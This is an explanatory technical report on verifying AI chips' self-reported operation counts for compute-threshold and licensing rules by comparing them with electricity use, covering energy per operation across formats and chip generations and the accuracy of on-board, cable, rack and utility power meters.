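# Checking on-chip operation counts against electricity use and other physical signals

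## What an on-chip operation count is and why it needs an outside check

AI chips are processors that do enormous amounts of arithmetic in parallel. Companies use thousands of them to train AI models, which means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers to improve its outputs, and then to run the finished models for customers. An on-chip operation count is a tally of the arithmetic a chip has done, produced by the chip itself in its circuits or its firmware, the low-level code that runs inside the device. Several proposals for governing AI would rely on these counts. A government might require a licence for training runs above a certain size, or two rival states might each promise to keep their training runs below a limit. In both cases, someone has to find out how much computation took place.

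The operator runs the chips. The verifier is an outside party, such as a regulator or a foreign government, that wants to check what the operator ran. (Some papers call the operator the prover.) The operator also holds the counter, so the verifier needs another way to check the count. A chip cannot compute without drawing electricity and giving off heat, and a verifier can measure both with instruments that don't interact with the chip's software. Researchers have only recently begun testing whether such measurements are good enough to confirm or contradict a count. Nearly all the direct experiments date from 2026, and they use one or two chips or simulated data.

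### Operations, and two ways to total them

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. A FLOP is an operation on floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as digits plus an exponent, much like scientific notation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines a model's training compute as the number of operations used to train it.

Suppose a chip can do at most 10^15 operations a second and averages 40% of that over a long run, a figure called its utilisation. It would need about 6.9 million hours to do 10^25 operations. Ten thousand such chips would need 29 days.

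An operation count can mean either of two totals. Model operations are the steps the algorithm requires, while hardware operations are all the steps the chips execute, including repeats. Suppose an operator declares a training run at 10^25 model operations. Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the model's output, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), so forward passes make up about a third of the total. The backward pass needs the forward pass's intermediate results, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so the chips often discard most of them and recompute them when needed. If the chips recompute every intermediate result once, the hardware total is about 1.33×10^25. If they recompute half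 of them a second time, it is about 1.5×10^25.

Duplicated operations don't change the finished model, but a perfect counter would include them, so its total can be 50% higher than an operator's honest declaration. The difference matters near a rule's threshold. A run with 0.8×10^25 model operations and 1.2×10^25 hardware operations is below a 10^25 threshold if the rule counts model operations, but above it if the rule counts hardware operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes duplicated operations among the practical problems that a verification scheme has to handle.

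Numeric format also complicates the count. Chips can represent numbers in 32-bit or 16-bit floating point or as 8-bit integers, and they often have separate circuits for floating-point and integer work. A counter attached only to the floating-point circuits would completely miss a job done in integers.

### How a chip can count

Processors already contain performance counters, small registers that count events inside the chip. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a technical study of add-on hardware for making AI computation verifiable, lists FLOP counts among the data these counters could supply. But reading the counters can greatly slow a job. Rahman and Tajdari cite an earlier monitoring proposal that used Nsight Compute, a profiling tool from the chip designer Nvidia, to collect detailed counters. This added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours.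 That slowdown makes the method impractical for a month of training.

The readings that are always available on Nvidia chips are much more limited. Rahman and Tajdari polled nine of them once a second, including power draw, temperature, clock speeds and memory in use, and none is an operation count. The reading labelled GPU utilisation gives the share of time in which the chip had some work running, so it can be 100% while most of the arithmetic units are idle. A developer who needs the total number of operations in a training run today therefore usually calculates it, either from the model's design and the amount of training data or by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rate.

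Petrie and Aarne point out that Nvidia reportedly puts between 10 and 40 small general-purpose cores on each GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common kind of AI chip), and that the cores handling system management can monitor everything on the chip. A firmware update could in principle make these cores log the chip's activity. The manufacturer would need to help, because many chips accept only firmware with its cryptographic signature.

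Purpose-built meters for AI chips exist mostly as proposals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which the chip would create a pair of cryptographic keys and keep the private one in a protected module. The chip would sign each measurement with the private key, and anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the measurement came from that chip. The meter could track uses of the arithmetic units, the volume of data moving to and from memory, joules of energy, or clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace the chip's work. The paper cites an argument that clock cycles are a good choice for a meter that tracks only one thing, because they are relatively easy to track and carry a lower risk of tampering. But they are only a proxy for operations, because the clock ticks whether or not the arithmetic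 units are busy. For the chip above, running at 40% utilisation, a count that assumed full use of the arithmetic units in every cycle would be two and a half times the true number.

Each meter covers only one chip, regardless of which operations it counts. A training run spreads over thousands of chips, and the same chips also serve customers and run experiments. Measuring a run therefore requires adding up the right readings over the right hours, and the operator is the one who knows which those are.

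### What licences and thresholds would do with the number

The most direct use of an operation count is to enforce a licence that runs out. In the scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe, a licence is a signed digital key that unlocks a fixed amount of work, such as a set number of operations. The meter counts down, and when the allowance is gone the chip shuts off or slows until its operator obtains a new key. Each licence carries a serial number and the identity of one chip, so an operator can't reuse an old key or copy it to other machines. Intel already sells a similar service that unlocks extra functions on certain chips for customers who buy a licence. The keys look easier to secure than the meter. If the meter undercounts, the chip can do more work under each licence than the issuer meant to allow.

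Thresholds are the use of operation counts that already exists in law. The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category that includes systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). Those duties have applied since August 2025. In the United States, an executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government, but it lasted only from October 2023 to January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses the 10^26 threshold.

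The 10^26 threshold may change. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, the AI developer Anthropic treated 10^26 as a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25.

Anthropic's reason is that the higher threshold misses capable models, including some of its own. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on 4 December that outsiders have generally overestimated the computing resources needed to train Claude, IT之家 reports. This shows how hard it is to enforce a threshold from outside. Developers usually keep these figures secret for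 competitive reasons, so outsiders had to guess, and the correction came only when Anthropic chose to publish one, which is also a self-report.

All of these thresholds rely on developers' own figures. It is also somewhat unclear which compute a developer should count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that pre-training, the first and largest stage, once made up 90–99% of training compute. Developers now use a lot of compute on later stages and on using one model to generate training data for another, and current rules often don't count this compute.

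Newer proposals also rely on operators' records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computation in GPU-hours, sorted by purpose, though they concede that the basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe data centres keeping registries of chip activity. A verifier would check the registries and then compare them with what the chips could have done in that time, a method known as compute accounting. An on-chip count would make all these records more exact, but it would make them more trustworthy only if the verifier could trust the counter.

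### The operator holds the counter

Chip security has mostly protected a chip's user from other people. With an on-chip operation count, the user may be the attacker, as O'Gara and colleagues stress. Such an attacker has physical access to the chip and as much time and equipment as they can afford.

Rahman and Tajdari, whose monitoring method depends on Nvidia's built-in readings, give the minimum conditions for trusting those readings when the operator owns the hardware. The operator must not be able to stop the polling or alter the values in the hardware, and must not be able to feed made-up readings into the channel to the verifier. Software can't guarantee either condition. Guaranteeing them would take a tamper-resistant path from the sensor to the verifier, with each reading signed along the way, and no such path is in service on the AI chips now in data centres.

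Their existing protections are partial. Secure Boot makes a chip reject unsigned firmware, but it can fail if an attacker disturbs the supply voltage while the chip is checking the signature. Petrie and Aarne call this the most common physical attack on Secure Boot. Nvidia's Confidential Computing runs code in a sealed environment and issues signed evidence of what it ran. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, it covered only a single server, and Nvidia did not claim that it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Baker and colleagues judge that on-chip features could give a verifier more information than any other verification layer, but they also list severe security problems, including chips from suppliers the verifier has no reason to trust.

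How much protection the chips need against tampering depends on who operates them. Petrie and Aarne think weaker protection may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break its own chips. It probably won't be enough between rival states, because a government that wanted to cheat could use its own laboratories to break the chips.

### What an electricity reading could catch

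Petrie and Aarne suggest using power measurements to check other readings, because power draw is hard to fake without physically modifying the equipment. Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts. One watt for one second is one joule, and 1,000 watts for one hour is one kilowatt-hour (kWh), or 3.6 million joules. If the chip from the earlier example draws 1,000 watts, the 10^25-operation run uses 6.9 million kWh, or 2.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation.

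Dividing a meter reading by the energy used per operation gives an estimate to compare with the chip's count. Because energy per operation varies with the numeric format and the kind of work, the estimate is a range of possible counts. The reading also has to come from a sensor outside the chip, because the chip's own power sensor reports through the same firmware as the counter, and an operator who can falsify one can probably falsify the other.

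Within those limits, an outside reading ought to catch four failures. The simplest is a counter that someone has switched off. The log then has a gap or a run of zeros, while the meter shows the chip drawing close to full power. This mismatch is visible without an exact figure for the energy used per operation.

An operator working under a licence or just below a threshold would want the counter to read low. The sign of a low reading is that the chip uses more energy than the counted operations can explain. This is harder to judge, because a correctly counted job that moves a lot of data through memory also uses more energy per operation than usual. A counter can also read low without any cheating. Chips commonly multiply two numbers and add a third in a single instruction, which by convention counts as two operations, so a counter that tallies instructions would give half the true figure.

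An operator who has to account for every chip-hour has a reason to inflate the count for approved work. If a chip spent half the day on an approved job and half on a secret one, doubling the approved job's count makes it appear to have taken the whole day. Electricity records reveal the inflation only if the chip was idle for the other half, because the count then implies more energy than the chip drew. If the secret job kept the chip busy, electricity use looks normal for a full day of work.

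Some chips will have no counter. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of chips without any such mechanism is growing fast, and that those chips will be harder to govern. Petrie and Aarne estimate that after a manufacturer starts building verification hardware into its designs, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. If a manufacturer began now, that would mean 2030 at the earliest. A chip without a counter still draws power through the same building supply as its neighbours, so a meter on the whole facility would register it. Neither the meter nor the count would cover a chip in a building the verifier doesn't know about.

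## How much energy one operation takes

The more the energy per operation can vary, the wider the range of operation counts consistent with an electricity reading. On one model of AI chip, researchers have measured from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (pJ) per operation, depending on what the chip was doing. A few identifiable causes account for most of that range, and a verifier might be able to check some of them.

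### From switching transistors to the power equation

A chip computes by switching transistors, and each switch moves a little charge onto or off a wire, so the chip behaves like a huge collection of tiny capacitors. Charging a capacitor takes energy proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) and to the square of the voltage. If a chip has total capacitance C and supply voltage V, and a fraction α of that capacitance switches during each clock tick, then each tick uses αCV² of energy. At f ticks per second, the switching power is αCV²f.

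A chip also draws static power, which has nothing to do with switching. For example, some current leaks through transistors even when they are off. The total power is therefore:

P = αCV²f + P_static

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, rewrite this textbook relation in terms of operations. If the chip completes N operations per tick, its operation rate is F = N × f. Replacing f with F/N gives:

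P = rF + P₀, where r = αCV²/N

Here r is the energy per operation. P₀ is the overhead power, which covers leakage, idle draw, cooling and the chip's connections to the rest of the machine.

r doesn't depend directly on the clock frequency. At a fixed voltage, doubling the clock frequency doubles the switching power, but it also doubles the number of operations finished per second, so each operation uses the same energy. The clock affects r only indirectly, because a chip needs a higher voltage to run at a high clock speed, and r rises with the square of the voltage.

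The straight-line relation holds well as long as the kind of work stays the same. Kimpson and colleagues tested it on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020. They filled a ten-second window with a fixed block of work, some extra matrix multiplications and then idle time. As they raised the extra work from nothing to 48% of the window, total energy rose in an almost perfectly straight line. Each extra operation used 0.53 pJ in int8 (8-bit integers) and 0.77 pJ in fp16 (16-bit floating point). These figures are close to the chip's minimum energy per operation, because the extra matrices contained only zeros.

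Different kinds of work have different lines of power against speed, though. A verifier can't plot a mixture of jobs and read r off the slope, because the jobs that run slower often use more energy per operation as well.

Overhead power also varies. Kimpson and colleagues took 25 readings of the A100 with no computation running. The lowest was 62.9 watts, on a cold card that no program had yet opened. The highest was 96.2 watts, immediately after a heavy job, and power fell to 76.5 watts over the next few readings. A verifier therefore can't measure the overhead once and subtract the same value every time, because it depends on what the chip was doing shortly before.

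### Four things that set the energy per operation

Nobody can look up α, C and N for a particular job, so Kimpson and colleagues regroup them, along with the voltage, into four factors that correspond to things an operator can choose: the numeric format, the values the chip multiplies, where the data sit in memory, and the supply voltage. The product of these factors is r.

The measurements came from an A100 repeatedly multiplying pairs of 2,048 × 2,048 matrices. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in AI models, and its operation count can be calculated from the size of the matrices (2 × 2,048³, or about 17 billion) without a counter. The tests covered all 60 combinations of five number formats, two memory arrangements and six kinds of data, and the energy used in each was divided by the number of operations. Int8 with zeros used the least energy per operation, 0.786 pJ,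 and fp32 (32-bit floating point) with the most demanding data used the most, 19.5 pJ. These figures are averages for a fully busy chip, so they include its overhead power. That is why the figure for int8 with zeros is higher here than the 0.53 pJ for each extra operation.

**Numeric format** has by far the largest effect. With the other choices fixed, the format that used the most energy per operation used 13.5 times as much as the one that used the least. Shorter numbers need less circuitry, and the chip can do more short operations per clock cycle. The gap is also wide on the A100 because ordinary fp32 work runs on general-purpose cores, while the shorter formats run on tensor cores, which are specialised for matrix multiplication. Tf32, a 32-bit format that keeps fewer digits than fp32, also runs on tensor cores and used less energy than fp32 as a result.

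**The values being multiplied** matter because a circuit uses energy when its bits change, and multiplying zeros by zeros changes very few. Kimpson and colleagues tried matrices of zeros, matrices with only four distinct values, random numbers with zeros in every other column, two kinds of ordinary random numbers, and a checkerboard of opposite bit patterns that flips every input bit at every step. The data that used the most energy used 1.88 times as much as the data that used the least. Ordinary random numbers used about as much as the checkerboard, so a job with ordinary data should be near the top of this range, and data full of zeros or repeated values near the bottom.

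**Where the data sit** changed the energy per operation by only 4%. The A100 has 40 megabytes of cache, which is fast memory on the chip itself, and a much larger main memory next to it. In one arrangement the chip kept reusing a single set of matrices that fitted in the cache. In the other it cycled through eight sets, so it had to fetch data from main memory each time. The result is specific to matrix multiplication, which uses each number about two thousand times after fetching it. Kimpson and colleagues expect a much bigger effect for work that reuses its data less.

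**Supply voltage** is the factor they did not measure, because the computing centre didn't allow them to set the clock, which stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz. They assume voltage changes the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5, because voltages are near 1 volt and vary by roughly 10% either way, and (1.1/0.9)² is about 1.5.

Other work suggests that the voltage effect is real and too large to ignore. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) found A100s in Meta's data centres running the same matrix multiplication at clock speeds up to 500 MHz apart. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) found that voltage on the B200, a newer Nvidia chip, barely changes at low clock speeds and rises steeply near the top. It also tested *Wattchmen* (2026), a model that assigns an amount of energy to each type of instruction, based on small tests at the chip's top clock speed. Real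 jobs ran at lower clock speeds because of the chip's power limit, and *Wattchmen* overestimated their energy by 21% on average. Some of that error probably has causes other than voltage, but adding a realistic voltage curve to a similar model cut its average error from 2.3% to under 1%.

*Pagoda* (2025) compared 96 power settings on small AI chips meant for use outside data centres, and energy per FLOP was lowest at a medium clock speed of 0.7 GHz rather than the slowest one. This is probably because high speeds need more voltage, while at low speeds the overhead power is spread over fewer operations.

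The three factors that Kimpson and colleagues measured would multiply to a 26.5-fold range if they were independent. The observed range was 24.8-fold, so treating the factors as independent is a good approximation. Including their assumed voltage factor would widen the range to about 40-fold. A verifier who could confirm that a job ran in fp16 could rule out most of that range, since the fp16 runs varied only twofold, from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ.

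### Turning joules into a count

The simplest estimate of energy per operation divides a chip's published power limit by its rated speed. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion fp16 operations a second, and the version that Kimpson and colleagues tested has a power limit of 400 watts. That gives about 1.3 pJ per operation, which is inside the measured fp16 range. But real jobs don't reach the rated speed. The fastest fp16 rate in the same A100 experiments was 247 trillion operations a second, which at 400 watts would mean 1.6 pJ per operation.

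The same calculation for other formats gives very different counts from the same electricity:

| Format on the A100 | Rated speed (trillion operations a second) | Energy per operation at 400 W | Operations in one hour (0.4 kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 19.5 | 20.5 pJ | 7.0 × 10^16 |
| tf32 | 156 | 2.6 pJ | 5.6 × 10^17 |
| fp16 | 312 | 1.3 pJ | 1.1 × 10^18 |
| int8 | 624 | 0.64 pJ | 2.2 × 10^18 |

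An A100 running at full power for an hour could have done 7 × 10^16 operations or 32 times as many. The chip's rated fp32 speed is 19.5 trillion operations a second and its measured maximum energy is 19.5 pJ, but the matching digits are a coincidence.

On newer chips, the number format can decide whether a run crosses a legal threshold. Nvidia's specifications for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin GPUs list training speeds of 80 × 10^18 operations a second in tf32, 160 × 10^18 in fp16 and 1.4 × 10^21 in NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. In one day at those speeds, the site would use about 2.4 million kWh in any of the three formats, but it would do about 7 × 10^24 operations in tf32, 1.4 × 10^25 in fp16 or 1.2 × 10^26 in NVFP4. The tf32 total is below the EU's 10^25 threshold, the fp16 total is above it, and the NVFP4 total is also above California's 10^26 threshold.

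Utilisation also changes the conversion, because a chip doing less work still draws overhead power. Suppose an A100 has 80 watts of overhead and each fp16 operation uses an extra 1.3 pJ. At 246 trillion operations a second, the chip draws 320 + 80 = 400 watts, or an average of 1.6 pJ per operation. At a tenth of that speed, it draws 32 + 80 = 112 watts, or about 4.6 pJ per operation. So 0.4 kWh would cover about 8.9 × 10^17 operations at the higher speed but only 3.2 × 10^17 at the lower one. *Energy Calculus* (2026) also notes that a GPU at 10% utilisation uses much more than 10% of its peak power.

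The 2.5 pJ calculated earlier for a 1,000-watt chip at 40% utilisation is also an average of this kind. A verifier who used it to estimate the energy added by one more operation would get too high a figure, because a chip that is already switched on uses its overhead energy whether or not it does the extra operation.

### Why data-heavy work costs more

A chip uses energy to move numbers as well as to do arithmetic on them. Kimpson and colleagues cite an estimate that reading from main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as reading from on-chip memory. This difference matters less when the chip does more arithmetic with each number it fetches from main memory.

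The A100 matrix multiplication reads two matrices and writes one, moving about 12.6 million numbers for 17 billion operations, or nearly 1,400 operations per number. At the other extreme, *ClusterBench* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) stresses a GPU's memory with a loop that repeatedly multiplies two numbers, adds a third and stores the result. Each pair of operations reads three numbers and writes one, so the loop does only half an operation per number moved.

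On the A100, such a loop would spend nearly all its time waiting for memory. The 80-gigabyte version can move at most 2,039 gigabytes a second. If the loop ran in fp16, at 2 bytes per number, it would move 8 bytes for every two operations, which limits it to about 510 billion operations a second, or about one six-hundredth of the chip's rated speed. Even if the chip drew only 100 watts, a little more than its highest idle reading, it would use an average of almost 200 pJ per operation. It would probably draw more than that, because the memory would be running at full speed.

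Few AI jobs are that extreme, but even the jobs that do the most arithmetic use some energy to move data. Liu and colleagues measured an 8-bit floating-point multiplication of two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices on a B200. With the routine that the widely used PyTorch software picks by default, data movement took 17.9% of the energy: 8.0% for reading from the chip's shared cache, 3.8% for main memory, and the rest for passing data between the two halves of the chip and delivering it to the compute units.

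Better software can reduce the energy per operation. The best routine in Nvidia's library used 403 millijoules for that multiplication, or about 0.37 pJ per operation. Liu and colleagues wrote a routine that moves less data, and it used 381 millijoules, or about 0.35 pJ per operation. An operator could therefore cut its energy per operation by 5% with a software update, without changing the chip, the format or the number of operations.

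Real AI models also do work that a simple matrix test leaves out. Kimpson and colleagues took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small open language model, converted it mostly to int8 and ran it on real text. Each extra operation used 2.5 or 3.2 pJ, depending on the shape of the computation, which is about five to six times the energy of an int8 operation on zeros. It is also more than the fp16 matrix multiplications used, which was at most 2.19 pJ with overhead included. The layer uses real data instead of zeros, does some of its work in fp16 and probably moves more data per operation, but the experiment doesn't show how much each of these contributes.

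A single conversion rate is therefore only a rough guide, even on one chip. When Liu and colleagues predicted the energy of various B200 jobs from a fixed energy per FLOP, the average error was 5.9% and the worst was 25%. Those jobs were mostly dense matrix multiplications, so a more varied mix of work would probably give larger errors.

### Differences between chip generations

Newer chips do more operations per joule, so a conversion rate from one generation will be wrong for the next. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) rates the H100, the A100's successor, at up to 1.4 trillion fp16 operations a second per watt. That is about 0.7 pJ per operation, compared with 1.3 pJ for the A100. A verifier who used the A100's figure for a building full of H100s would estimate a little over half the true count.

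Estimates of the long-run trend differ. The 40% a year in Epoch AI's title covers leading chips from several makers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) considers only the fastest Nvidia data-centre GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025, and finds that fp16 operations per watt rose by 55.4% a year. Both figures use rated speed and power.

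Recent gains are smaller when the format stays the same. Nvidia's figures for the 100-megawatt site imply 4 × 10^15 fp16 operations a second per Rubin GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives the power as roughly 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, which works out at 0.45 pJ per operation. From the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026, fp16 efficiency improved only about 1.6-fold, where a 40% annual gain would have given nearly 4-fold. Much of the improvement has been in shorter formats. Nvidia rates the Rubin site 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit floating point, whereas the A100 is only twice as fast in int8 as in fp16. So the format a developer uses matters more with each new generation, and an electricity meter can't detect it.

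Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per watt rose by only 19.4% a year over the same period. Data-heavy work therefore benefits less from a new chip, and the gap in energy per operation between it and arithmetic-heavy work has been widening.

Few studies have directly measured the energy efficiency of real work across GPU generations. *Energy efficiency of a GPU-based computing system for High Energy Physics experiments* (2026) compared Nvidia GPUs on software that filters particle collisions at CERN. Two GPUs from the A100's generation, though made with a different manufacturing process, handled 237 to 324 collision events per joule. A version of the H100 handled 534, and a workstation GPU from the B200's generation handled 581, only 9% more. This is weak evidence about AI training, but it suggests that rated gains may not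 carry over to other kinds of work.

### Differences between chips of the same model

Two chips of the same model don't use exactly the same energy, because manufacturing is slightly uneven and some chips run hotter than others. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, and the limits of each range agreed to within 2–3%, which is reassuring, though the sample is very small.

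Larger studies have mostly measured speed. Ujeniya and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication on 304 A100s between November 2025 and July 2026, and performance varied by less than 5%. Golden and colleagues tested more than 20,000 Nvidia GPUs of several generations in Meta's data centres and found a spread of 1.6% to 14% between chips of the same type, depending on the type and the size of the calculation. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022), a study of five computing centres, reported an average variation of 8% and a maximum of 22%.

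Whether these differences in speed mean differences in energy depends on what slowed the chip down. When a chip runs at its power limit, a job's time is roughly the energy it uses divided by that limit, as Liu and colleagues point out. At that limit, a chip that takes 5% longer uses about 5% more energy for the same operations. But a chip that slows down because it is too hot may also draw less power, so its energy per operation could stay the same or fall. Golden and colleagues found that software temperature limits accounted for 76% of the clock changes in one of their tests, so their 14% doesn't measure the spread in energy.

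Memory-heavy work shows the opposite pattern. Ujeniya and colleagues found that the memory loop's speed varied by less than 0.05% on 160 A100s, but power draw varied widely, so the energy per operation must have varied just as widely. Liu and colleagues found that their energy model must be recalibrated for each card, even when the cards are the same model.

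## Where power and heat can be measured, and how accurately

A verifier that estimates operations from energy use can measure electricity at almost any point between the site entrance and the chip. The utility's line enters the site, transformers and backup batteries pass the power on to the racks, power supplies in each server lower the voltage, and regulators beside the chip lower it again. Meters close to the chip include little unrelated equipment, but a large site needs thousands of them, all inside machines the operator runs. A few meters are enough at the site entrance, but they also measure the cooling, the network and everything else in the building.

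### The sensor on the chip's own board

Most data-centre AI chips come with a power sensor. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, took several Nvidia cards apart to see how the sensor works. Current going to the chip passes through a resistor of a few thousandths of an ohm. A small circuit reads the voltage across the resistor, which is proportional to the current, and a microcontroller sends the result to Nvidia's software. The reading covers the whole board, including the memory.

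Nvidia's documentation gave the error of the GPU's power sensor as ±5 watts. Yang and colleagues tested more than 70 GPUs and compared the sensor with an external meter on the 20 or so they could physically reach. They found that the error was proportional to the power drawn and within ±5% for most cards, which is ±35 watts for an H100 drawing 700 watts. Each card's percentage error was very steady, so a card that reads 3% high at low power reads about 3% high at full power. Cards of the same model had different errors, probably because of small differences between resistors.

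The external meter could also be off by nearly 5% at 12 volts and 150 watts, given its rated tolerances of ±0.1 volts and ±0.5 amps. But a fault in the meter should have shifted every card's readings the same way, so the differences between cards probably come from the cards.

Timing caused much larger errors than calibration. The A100 and H100 report a new power value every 100 milliseconds, but each value covers only the latest 25. Suppose a chip alternates between 400 watts for 25 milliseconds and 100 watts for 75. The true average is 175 watts, but the sensor could report anything from 100 to 400, depending on where its window falls. When Yang and colleagues ran a load with a 100-millisecond cycle on an A100, the standard deviation of the error reached 30%. In single runs of nine ordinary programs, the uncorrected readings had an average error of 39%. Repeating each program, adding short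 delays and discarding the first readings reduced this to 4.9%. A training run lasts for weeks, so most of these timing errors should cancel out, unless the job's power cycle stays synchronized with the sensor's window.

Later chips haven't clearly improved on this. Nvidia's GH200, which puts a GPU and a general-purpose processor in one package, measured GPU power for only 20 of every 100 milliseconds, and one reading labelled as GPU power also included the processor. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) compared the built-in sensors of two Nvidia cards with a meter on the whole server, and the two readings rose together in an almost perfectly straight line. That shows the sensors are consistent, but a sensor that always reads 5% low would also give a straight line. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), a study for planning whole data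 centres, still uses an error of ±5% for Nvidia's readings, and *HPC HW Power Monitoring*, an online guide to supercomputer power meters, gives ±5–10%.

AMD's MI250X and MI300A chips have a faster counter, which updates a running total of energy every millisecond. McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues (2026) studied both chips on the Frontier and Portage supercomputers in *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes*. AMD doesn't document how it smooths its power readings, so the team calculated power from the energy total instead.

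None of these sensors is independent of the chip, because they report through its firmware and driver, and an ordinary update can change what the readings mean. On several Nvidia models, one driver version shortened the averaging window from a second to a tenth of a second, and a later version changed it back. The operator can also open the case and alter the sensing circuit. Some hobbyists short-circuit the sensing resistor so that the card's power reading is too low and the card draws more than its power limit.

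*The Energy Blind Spot* (2026) found that Nvidia's GB10, a chip for small AI computers outside data centres, has more than 70 kinds of event counter on its processor but no energy reading through any supported interface. A verifier would need an external meter to check those counters against electricity use.

### A probe on the supply cable

A probe between the power supply and the card can measure power without the manufacturer's software. *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025) describes one with a published design that anyone can build. It senses the current from the magnetic field the current produces, measures the voltage separately because the supply voltage shifts under load, and multiplies the two 20,000 times a second. Some laboratory probes sample 10 million times a second, but a monthly total needs a far lower rate.

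A plug-in card draws up to 75 watts through its slot and the rest through one or more cables, so a complete measurement needs a sensor on each path. For a cable carrying up to 240 watts, the worst-case error is ±5 watts. The two slot sensors have worst-case errors of ±4.2 and ±1.2 watts. If all three errors were at their maximum and in the same direction on a card drawing 315 watts, the total error would be about 10 watts, or 3%.

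The parts for one PowerSensor3 cost less than €100, so equipping 10,000 chips would cost about €1 million in parts. The chips themselves would cost $300 million at the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues assume.

Installation is the harder problem because many of the chips in large AI clusters plug straight into a server's circuit board, leaving no cable to probe. Baker and colleagues expect that measuring such chips precisely might mean redesigning the server to fit an interposer, a thin connecting layer, between each chip and its power supply. A large site would need thousands of interposers, and an international agreement might need millions.

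### Server and rack meters

Many servers measure their own total power. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) took readings at three points on a server with two of Nvidia's recent Blackwell GPUs. The energy counters on the GPUs and CPUs gave ten readings a second. The server's management controller, a small separate computer on the main board, gave one reading a second for the whole machine. The two GPUs can draw up to 600 watts each and the two CPUs are rated at 330 watts each, so the CPUs account for more than a third of the combined rating, which excludes memory, fans and network cards.

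The better built-in server meters are about as accurate as a cable probe. *HPC HW Power Monitoring* describes HDEEM, a system in servers made by Atos that samples the whole server's power 1,000 times a second with an uncertainty of ±2%. The sensors on the Frontier and Portage server boards update ten times a second, and McDaniel and colleagues report that tests during product development found them to be within 5% and 1% of the true value, respectively.

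Those board sensors sit upstream of the last voltage conversion, so they read slightly higher than the sensors on the chips. On Portage, two of the four chips in each server also share their supply lines with network cards. McDaniel and colleagues could easily correct for this by subtracting 30 watts from each of those two readings, because the cards' draw was constant. For readings taken further from the chip, the equipment to subtract is larger and its draw changes more.

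The operator controls all of these built-in meters through the server's firmware. A verifier could instead install its own meters on the power distribution units, the industrial power strips that feed the servers in a rack. Rack-level meters accurate to about ±1% are widely available. At 72 chips per rack, 10,000 chips would need about 140 meters.

### The utility meter and power usage effectiveness

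The most accurate meters are the ones furthest from the chips, because large electricity bills are based on their readings. The American standards body ANSI recognises accuracy classes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, numbered by their permitted percentage error in either direction. The UK government's *Private Network Agreement Annex 7* (2017) sets limits for circuits above 100 megavolt-amperes, roughly the supply of a 100-megawatt site. The error must stay within ±0.5% when the current is between 10% and 120% of its rated value, but can be ±1.5% below 5%. A new site with few chips installed might operate in that less accurate range.

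Accuracy limits are looser for meters in service. *ANSI Standards Update* (Hardy, 2020) reports that many utilities have historically used a 2% threshold when testing meters in the field. At a 100-megawatt site, an error of even ±0.5% is 500 kilowatts, enough to power about 280 Rubin GPUs at 1.8 kilowatts each.

Electricity billing meters are slow. Large British sites, for example, are billed on their use in each half hour. These meters are harder for the operator to alter because the utility or a metering company usually runs them. Under a treaty between rival states, though, the utility may belong to the state being inspected.

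A utility meter also measures the electricity used by everything else on the site. Engineers describe this extra electricity with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.25 means cooling, power conversion and other services use 25 kilowatt-hours for every 100 that reach the computers.

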